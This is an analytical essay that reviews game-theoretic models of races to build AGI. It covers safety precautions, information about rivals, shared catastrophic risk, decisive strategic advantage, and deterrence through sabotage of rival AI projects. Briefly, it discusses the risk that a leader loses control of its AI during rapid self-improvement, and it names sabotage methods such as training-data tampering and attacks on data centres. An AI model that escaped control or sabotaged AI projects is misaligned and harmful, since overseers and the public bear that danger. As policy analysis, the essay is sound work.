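These numbers are based on the assumption that the lab can always gain by pushing capability further. Once capability reaches a practical limit, the lab has no more restraint to give up, so extra safety work only reduces risk. One commenter doubted that AI developers were holding back much, in which case safety work would lead to little risk compensation. The post's author mostly agreed about the present, but expected restraint, and therefore risk compensation, to matter more once systems offered enormous benefits and large risks.

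Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers who do face restrained rivals sometimes delay releasing partial safety results until those results are good enough to reduce the risk substantially. Another option is to make a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over the dangerous one.

### Luck and knowledge of rivals

Both states in Stafford and colleagues' model always know how far the other has got. Emery-Xu and colleagues return to a single choice of precautions and compare the three information cases of the 2013 model, but with luck added. If k is a state's score, state 1 wins with probability

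exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

A state can gain a lead of 0.1 by giving up a tenth of its precautions. With that lead, it wins 52% of the time when the race's decisiveness, m, is 1, rising to 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that states are at least as safe when they know no one's capability, including their own, as when each knows only its own. In their model, unlike the 2013 one, public information becomes safer than private information once luck matters enough, even at high enmity. With e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, this switch happens at about m = 6.

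The reversal comes mainly from what luck does to evenly matched rivals. In the 2013 model, two states that know they are equal drop all precautions, because the smallest cut wins the race. With luck, a cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by only mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut costs ε/2, because the state wins half the time. The two balance at

s = 2/(em),

and both states stay fully safe if em is at most 2. At e = 0.9, the safety level is 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.74 when m is 3.

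Risk-taking responds more slowly to luck when states' capabilities are private. A weak state cannot tell that its rival is far ahead, so it keeps taking risks in the hope that the rival is weak too. Luck also lets weak, careless states win more often. If capabilities are public, states that are far apart know it and have little reason to neglect safety.

The case for secrecy is therefore narrower than the 2013 result suggests. Even when luck plays no part in the race, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49% under both private and public information when e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44. The risk falls to 20% if states know nothing about any state's capability, including their own, but governments can rarely choose that case because a state usually has some idea of its own capability.

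### Decisiveness grows as a race goes on

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology iterates on an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb could work and of how long it would take. American spending then grew, and by 1944 the project had cost 0.4% of GDP.

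By the same reasoning, AI progress would be more decisive if it came mostly from more computing power than if it depended on an unknown scientific idea. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable makes pausing rational in more cases, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

States act on how decisive they believe a race to be, so overconfidence can itself cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may lead states to give up precautions for an advantage that cutting corners would not bring.

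Emery-Xu and colleagues also match historical races to the information cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind but could not see its rival's true position, so it built quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, while it had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. They think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the buildup.

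Openness had the opposite effect when the two countries were close in the race. The Soviet Union publicly launched its first satellite in October 1957, and President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, sped up the American programme. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

The examples illustrate the theory more than they test it. The missile case involved a bluff, but states in the model cannot lie about their capabilities. Building more missiles also may not have meant taking fewer precautions with each one.

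### Hiding progress and hiding restraint

Competitors can hide whether they have stopped racing as well as how capable they are. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that sees its rival stop will eventually stop too. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and catastrophe is certain. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Under a condition on payoffs, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

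Transparency can still backfire if firms suspect that a rival might never stop. With very little trust, the race always continues until catastrophe. At intermediate levels of trust, either stopping immediately or racing to catastrophe can be an equilibrium. Faster detection can remove the equilibrium in which firms stop immediately, because each firm loses little by waiting for confirmation and neither wants to stop first. That equilibrium returns once detection is fast enough.

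In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can pause and resume as often as they like. They also consider AI systems that stay hidden inside a company until it deploys them, and find that a longer delay before deployment makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Armstrong and colleagues' advice to keep capabilities secret is therefore most plausible when close rivals are in a decisive race and have no prospect of coordinating. If each rival is willing to slow down once it sees the other doing so, secrecy hides the evidence they need.

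## Whether a catastrophe that hits everyone deters anyone

A worse catastrophe lowers enmity, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026), by the finance researcher David Tan, argues that even the threat of a terrible one would not stop every race. In Tan's model, the damage from a catastrophe that hits both competitors has no effect on when they launch.

### Three thresholds

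Two states compete to launch AGI, and the race ends as soon as one of them does. AGI is worth V to the winner, launching costs an investment I, and a catastrophe costs each state D. If the loser gets nothing from a safe launch, the expected payoffs are

first to launch: sV − (1 − s)D − I

follower: −(1 − s)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − s)D, is the same in both lines because staying out of the launch does not protect the follower. This loss cancels when a state compares the two, which leaves sV > I as the condition for launching.

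Tan sets this launch threshold beside two others. At the break-even value, launching is worth as much to a state as today's situation, which counts as 0. At the social value, the two states' payoffs add up to 0. With s = 0.8 and I = 1, the thresholds are:

| Threshold | Value of V | D = 20 | D = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | I/s | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Break-even | (I + (1 − s)D)/s | 6.25 | 11.25 |
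| Social | (I + 2(1 − s)D)/s | 11.25 | 21.25 |

Tan calls the range between the launch and break-even thresholds the "suicide region". In this range, states launch even though they expect to end up worse off than they are today. With V = 3 and D = 20, launching first is worth −2.6 and following is worth −4, so both states try to go first, although neither would launch if it were alone.

The width of the region is the break-even threshold minus the launch threshold, or (1 − s)D/s. That is 5 when D is 20 and 10 when D is 40. (Tan's formula subtracts them in the opposite order, which makes the width negative, but Tan is right that the region grows with D.) States launch at 1.25 in both cases, so the larger D doesn't make them keener to launch and only makes launching worse for them.

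More safety research narrows the region. Tan assumes that the remaining risk shrinks exponentially with research time, so doubling the time that produced a safety level of 0.8 would raise the level to 0.96. The region's width would then fall from 5 to 0.83.

D cancels within each state's own comparison. The result only requires each state to expect the same chance of catastrophe whoever launches. Tan attributes the cancellation to both states bearing the same cost, but their costs can differ. If one state put D at 20 and the other at 200, both would still launch at 1.25.

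If a state would be as safe as its rival, p equals q, and any enmity above zero is enough to make it launch, ignoring the investment cost. With V = 3 and D = 20, e is 3/23, or 0.13, so a state whose rival carries a 20% risk would tolerate a risk p* of up to 30% itself. Raising D to 200 lowers e to 0.015 and p* to 21%, which is still above 20%. A worse catastrophe therefore restrains only a state that would be less safe than its rival.

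### Fear of defeat and faith in one's own safety

Tan writes that the first state to reach AGI would end the other state's sovereignty, but in the payoffs above the loser only misses the prize. Suppose a rival's safe win also lowers the follower's payoff by E. That payoff becomes −(1 − s)D − sE, and the launch threshold becomes I/s − E.

Fear of defeat therefore lowers the launch threshold by E, from 1.25 to 0.25 when E = 1. When E = 2, the threshold is −0.75, so a state would launch even a system with negative value to it, just to keep the rival from winning. The break-even threshold doesn't change, because it compares launching with today's situation, so the suicide region widens by E. The social threshold rises by E, since even a safe launch now harms the loser.

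Tan also considers a state that thinks its own safety level, s₁, is higher than its rival's, s₂. The advantage of launching over following is then

s₁V − I + D(s₁ − s₂).

The last term is the "saviour premium", the expected harm that a state believes it prevents by launching before a less careful rival. D no longer cancels out and now favours launching. With s₁ = 0.8, s₂ = 0.75 and D = 20, the premium is 1, which covers the whole investment, so the launch threshold drops to 0. Those most afraid of catastrophe then have the strongest reason to race, and several heads of AI companies have justified racing this way.

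The saviour premium, like any argument that a rival is careless, is separate from enmity. It is dangerous because both states can believe they are the safer one, and at most one can be right. The same term deters a state that admits it is less safe. Swapping the two safety levels raises that state's launch threshold to 2.67.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that people survive, would not slow the race by itself. It would raise estimates of D, which cancels out, and might speed up states that think they are safer than their rivals. This conclusion seems too strong even within the model, because a disaster would probably also lower estimates of the safety level s, which does not cancel out. If both states lowered their estimate of s from 0.8 to 0.5, the launch threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2, because a system that fails half the time is worth less to the state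 that launches it.

### Whether the rival would wait

The cancellation also depends on the rival launching if the state holds back. Tan defends this assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

Suppose instead that the rival launches with probability r and that otherwise nothing changes. Holding back is then worth −r(1 − s)D, and the launch threshold is (I + (1 − r)(1 − s)D)/s.

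| Chance that the rival launches anyway | Threshold if D = 20 | Threshold if D = 40 | Threshold if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.75 | 2.25 | 26.25 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 6.25 | 126.25 |
| 0% | 6.25 | 11.25 | 251.25 |

Being 90% sure that the rival will launch is almost the same as being certain when the catastrophe is moderate, but when it is enormous, the 10% chance that the rival won't launch dominates the decision. The claim that no catastrophe is large enough to deter a racer therefore holds only if the racer is very close to certain that the rival will launch.

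Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike first survives, so waiting is worth about 0 and a larger D raises the threshold for attacking. Tan argues that the AI race differs because it has no retaliatory strike. But retaliation makes waiting safe by giving the other side a reason to wait, and other reasons could do the same. Tan accepts that a leader who could verify that its rival was far from launching would go back to the break-even threshold, but expects a sprint once the technology is nearly ready.

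One model produces both results. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below ½. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c.

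If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country gains by accelerating only if (½ − x)(A − B) is greater than the shared harm, c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, this is 2.4, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 2, but mutual restraint is an equilibrium if c is 3. If its rival accelerates, the country suffers c whatever it does, so c can't deter it and accelerating is always better.

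Abraham and colleagues assume that a second accelerating country does not increase the danger. A commenter on the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers the case where the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe. In that case, each additional builder adds risk, and pausing can be the better choice even if the rival builds.

Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Both answers make a pause depend on what rivals do, which is closer to the coordination case than to the case of a rival certain to launch. They are weak evidence, though, because agreeing to a hypothetical pause does not commit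 anyone to pausing.

### When a careful competitor can still win

In Tan's model, a state that holds back has no chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues give it one. Racing carries a 15% risk in their model and pausing none, and they sort the results into four "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Trust:** both pausing and both racing are equilibria.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.
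- **Preemption:** both states race.

Their thresholds can be rewritten so that, for a given lead and level of technological uncertainty, only e matters. At the lower of the two uncertainty levels they plot, the worlds cover these ranges of enmity:

| World | States level | One state ahead, with an 88% chance of winning if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Below 0.10 | Below 0.22 |
| Trust | 0.10 to 0.39 | Does not occur |
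| Subversion | Does not occur | 0.22 to 0.43 |
| Preemption | Above 0.39 | Above 0.43 |

In this model, a worse catastrophe lowers e, which can end the race or lead a state to pause even if its rival would keep racing. A state that pauses against an equally capable racer still wins 18% of the time, and no catastrophe follows when it wins. Pausing reduces the overall risk from 15% to 12.3%, but it also reduces the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, so only a state with e below 0.10 would pause alone.

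That limit depends heavily on how much luck affects who wins. Halving this uncertainty lowers the limit from 0.10 to below 0.02, because a state that pauses then almost never wins. As the uncertainty approaches zero, so does the limit, which gives Tan's result again.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%, but in one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These answers concern the risk from AI in general, not the extra risk of racing instead of pausing, so the 15% is better treated as an illustration.

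A lower risk would encourage racing at some levels of e and pausing at others. If racing carried a 5% risk, evenly matched states would both race at any e above 0.25, compared with 0.39 before. But each would pause alone at any e below 0.16, compared with 0.10 before, because the model ties the speed gained to the risk taken, so a racing rival would gain less of an advantage.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived cost of losing control of AI is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. This trend would change nothing in Tan's model, but it matters in Roussel and colleagues' analysis because a pausing state may still win and its rival may pause too. The evidence suggests growing concern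 but does not show how governments weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory, so it is little help in estimating e.

### When competitors can respond to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely a catastrophe is instead of how bad it is. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed slower speed, g. Both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at rate β.

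The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises the danger of racing forever from a safe starting point:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
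- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so a large enough danger does deter these firms.

The rate β is the closest thing to enmity in this model, since it measures how much a rival's progress hurts a firm. The middle range, in which two firms can be stuck in a race that both would rather leave, has width (1 − g)β, so it disappears as β approaches zero. A higher β lets firms sustain pacing at lower levels of danger, because racing together is less profitable, but it does not lower the level at which racing stops being an equilibrium.

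Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, with an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm has a small lead and slows to the pace of safety research while the other catches up. If the rival then also slows to that pace, both stay safe permanently. If the rival never slows, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. The leader loses only about 1.5% by slowing for a rival that doesn't respond, but that loss is enough to keep the race going.

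Above the upper boundary, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. As long as the leader remains ahead, its own capability determines the danger, so slowing down gives it a period of safety. A leader in Tan's model gets no such period because its rival launches immediately.

Danger does not always deter firms whose capabilities already exceed what safety research can handle, because those capabilities stay dangerous during a pause. If the gap is large enough, waiting for safety research to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued exposure, so the firms keep racing.

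*Racing to Ruin* shows how rivalry can make firms stop later without keeping them from stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see each other stop go no further than the point where the hazard equals the proportional profit gain from advancing. In one example, advancing raises the value of the market at a rate of 0.3 and, for evenly matched firms, raises a firm's share of it at a rate of 0.5. The firms may therefore continue until the hazard reaches 0.8. If market shares did not depend on capability, the firms would stop at 0.3.

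### How much of the race comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, separates the incentives to race in a model of three AI labs. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research, and that research causes a third of the total hazard. The hazard from its rivals drops out of a lab's decision, much as D does in Tan's model, but a lab can reduce its own third by slowing down, so the prospect of a catastrophe partially deters it.

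Gan asks how much hazard an extra month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule that set one pace for all three labs, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing lab demands 8.3%, which has three parts:

| Reason for demanding a larger reduction | Percent per month |
|---|---|
| Later profits are worth less | 0.25 |
| The lab counts only its own third of the hazard | 0.50 |
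| Delay lowers its chance of taking the prize from rivals | 7.5 |

The racing labs reach the end of the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

Gan derives the 7.5 from assumptions rather than measuring it. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. Gan then sets the strength of the contest for the prize at whatever value would produce that much racing.

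The contest's share of the difference in risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the labs already count all the hazard from their own research closes only 39%. The average is 65%, and it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the weight to every benefit of speed.

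In the main case, the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser, and a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing, so e is 0.75. If a smaller prize left the winner with only twice as much, e would be 0.5, and the risk from racing would fall from 75% to 49% with the contest otherwise unchanged.

If only one lab adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Each lab in Gan's model commits to one pace, so none can promise to slow down only for as long as the others do. Such conditional promises are one way the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain pacing.

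## Why losing is thought to be final

The losing labs in Gan's model still get a quarter of what the winner gets. Many people who urge their country to race expect a loser to fare much worse. They think the first to build a sufficiently powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A competitor's enmity depends heavily on how likely it thinks this is.

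Suppose a rival's safe win would cost a state 0.8 if the win is decisive and 0.1 if it is not, on the scale where a catastrophe costs 1. If the state thinks a win would be decisive with probability d, its enmity is the expected loss:

e = 0.8d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.1 + 0.7d.

At even odds, e is 0.45, and at one in ten it is 0.17. Against a perfectly safe rival, these are also the highest chances of catastrophe the state would accept. The two cases differ only in what the state believes a win would bring.

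### Where the belief comes from

In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that a machine with human capabilities would soon surpass people. The statistician I. J. Good later warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine rapidly and repeatedly redesigns itself to be better. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) begins its account of runaway AI research with these two predictions. Both compared machines with people, while Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, also considered what such a machine would do for its owner. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) recount in *Against racing to AGI*.

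By 2024 the idea had entered policy debates. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that states with superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would have "complete dominance" over those without it. It also quotes Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The American government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. In September 2026 President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

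These statements do not all express the same belief. Aschenbrenner says that losers would be at the winner's mercy, but Trump's slogan does not specify what they would lose. Katzke and Futerman thought, at the time they wrote, that most American politicians still wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race, because economic growth has no finishing line. They argue that AI has no finishing line either unless it gives the winner a decisive advantage, and that without one, a country that comes second may catch up.

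A small lead becomes domination only if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the leader then pulls away from its rivals, and it turns its lead into military or economic control before they can respond. A state that gives each of these three steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, should put the chance of a decisive win at 51%, which makes e about 0.46. At 50% for each step, the chance is 12.5% and e is about 0.19. A state therefore needs considerable confidence in every step to believe that a win is as likely as not to be decisive.

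### AI that speeds up AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, they note, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Such a speedup would require AI to do almost all of the work, since any task left to people would hold up the rest. It would also require enough computing power to test the new ideas, and each improvement would have to keep making the next one easier to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this last condition as a key uncertainty. They say more data and computing power bring diminishing returns, but better algorithms might not.

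AI companies have automated part of this work. According to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26% of the company's research and development, up from under 1%. At OpenAI, AI agents put in 5.7 working days per researcher each day, up from 0.5. These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require cutting the time by 90%. But AI's share of the work is rising quickly, and AI can also speed up work that people still lead.

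The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, the best models have improved by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. A runaway process would make the yearly gains grow. But most of that period came before the recent jump in automation, so the steady trend is weak evidence of what the jump will do.

### Whether the leader can pull away

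Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would be decisive. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Dominance would therefore depend on the size of the lead, and they give several reasons why a large lead would be hard to get.

One reason a loss might not be final is that following is easier than leading. A developer that is behind can train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique known as distillation, or steal the better model outright. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where the highest level would stop a determined attack by a major state. Even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, as Katzke and Futerman note. They add that extreme security has drawbacks,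 since it may put off talented staff and would concentrate the work in fewer places, which are easier to attack.

The number of followers matters too. The United States has three leading AI companies and China has dozens of strong ones, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). One of the Chinese companies, Z.ai, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. Yet its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it came out, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

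Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 seem to contradict each other. In April Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford University estimate of 2.7%. In June the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6%, a record low, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But by December the best American model scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47. Huxiu reports that this 18-point gap was only 4 points in January.

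Part of the change comes from the test, which Artificial Analysis revised in October by adding more unpublished questions and harder practical tasks. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the same Chinese model had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1. Huxiu attributes this to a rapid series of American releases.

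CAISI found a similar difference between published and unpublished tests when it examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. DeepSeek's own results put the model about two months behind the leading American models, but CAISI's put it about eight months behind. The model scored 90% on a published test of graduate-level science, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished programming test, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

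Imitation may copy some abilities better than others. American and British government testers found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs, as a possible reason. Hacking is one of the abilities a state would most want if it meant to dominate others.

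Measured in months, the gap has been more stable. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may reach nine months as the United States restricts chip exports and American companies crack down on distillation. These figures are approximate because companies release models at irregular intervals. The estimate depends on whether one compares a lagging model with the leading model just above it, the one just below it, or a trend line, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

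Those who expect a decisive win can reply that past gaps are a poor guide to a race in which AI does the research. Suppose the follower is eight months behind when the leader automates its research and becomes ten times as fast. When the follower reaches the same point eight months later, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 80 months at the old pace. The follower is still eight months behind, but its systems now differ from the leader's as much as those of nearly seven years ago differ from today's.

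Theft would shrink that lead. A follower that could steal the leader's latest model every month would never be more than ten months behind, measured at the pace of progress before automation. But it would still have to run the stolen model on its own chips. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek, so DeepSeek could run far fewer copies of the model to do research. The size of the lead after automation would depend on computing power as well as secrecy.

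Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that even an intelligence explosion might not give anyone a decisive advantage, because very fast progress makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI. This is a good reason not to race, but it concerns the rival's risk, q, and does not lower enmity.

### Turning a lead into control

Katzke and Futerman argue that a better AI would bring a decisive military advantage only if the leap in capability were so sudden that rivals couldn't keep up or intervene, and only if it overcame their nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might overcome nuclear weapons by finding every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or by producing a missile defence that works. They also describe a lesser kind of dominance, in which a state could subdue others without cancelling their nuclear deterrent, for instance by destroying their infrastructure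 with a cyberweapon.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, trucks, aircraft and hidden stockpiles all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse it in full. The defender has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and launchers that move at random. Even if missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, perhaps by the same routes as illegal drugs.

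Fearon gives the example of North Korea. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. By the same reasoning, enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

Military adoption also takes time. An AI might design an excellent swarm of drones, but someone would have to build the factories and the armed forces would have to learn to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Slow progress in robotics suggests the same, since military strength still depends largely on having many weapons.

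Rendall and colleagues are less willing to rule out a decisive win. They argue that a threat is not improbable just because people find it hard to imagine. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who compare people wondering how a superintelligence might defeat them to gorillas wondering how humans might. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think a decisive win is likely. Control over a nuclear-armed rival seems the hardest of the three steps to justify.

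A country without nuclear weapons has more to fear. Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker seize territory from such a country, or seize disputed territory that a nuclear power would not risk nuclear war to keep. A loser could also suffer a great deal without being conquered, for example if the winner dominated its economy. The example with only two possible losses, 0.8 and 0.1, leaves out these cases in between.

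### A prize that invites attack

A rival that expects to be subjugated has a reason to stop the leader by force. Katzke and Futerman argue that this makes a race for a decisive advantage self-defeating. Proponents of racing assume that superintelligence would provide such an advantage and that states understand this. If so, a nuclear-armed rival will see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might prefer a limited attack on data centres to permanent defeat. The rival may keep pace by spying on the project and copying its research, but if it cannot spy, it has more reason to attack.

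They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its progress, but this would be hard because such a large project uses a lot of power and equipment. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be very close and the United States would have no lead time to use for safety work.

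In their own example, adding a risk of war can change whether the United States should build superintelligence. They suppose that building it gives the United States a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they treat as equally bad, so the United States builds. But if building also carries a 15% chance of provoking a war just as bad as losing control, the risk from building rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, and holding back is better.

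Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone racer gets 4 and each side gets 3 if neither races. Because a lead may not be decisive, they cut the lone racer's payoff to 3, so it gains nothing over mutual restraint. Racing is still better against a rival that races. The tie between the two payoffs is an assumption, and they warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers.

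Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that saw a rival trying for dominance would first spy on the project, then sabotage it secretly, for instance by tampering with its training data or bribing staff. If that failed, it could attack the data centres' cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection, because a buried one would take three to five times as long to build and saboteurs could still reach it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the threat alone might be enough, if it led countries to police themselves and avoid provocative projects.

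Sabotage could reduce the pressure to race by giving a state another way to stop its rival. If a perfectly safe rival is about to win and nothing else can stop it, a state with e = 0.45 will accept up to a 45% chance of catastrophe to win first. If the state values today's situation at 0.95 and sabotage would stop the rival three times out of four, holding back is worth 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.55, or 0.85, and the tolerable risk falls to 15%. If sabotage also carries a 10% chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe, holding back is worth 0.765 and the tolerable risk is 23.5%.

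Such deterrence probably would not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving less to attack. Stronger security might also rule out quiet sabotage and leave missiles as the only option. A state could then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. Deterrence also works only if each side believes the other takes the danger seriously enough to attack.

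Rendall and colleagues have doubts about whether leaders would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion might change leaders' minds. That could happen even if a decisive advantage is impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do.

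### Whether companies can lose for good

For a company, a final defeat would mean losing its customers with no chance to win them back. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold all top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index. The best models of OpenAI and Google both score 62, only 3 points behind Anthropic's, according to Qi. The market is concentrated, but no single company has won it. These rankings don't measure sales, which also depend on price and on how easily customers can switch.

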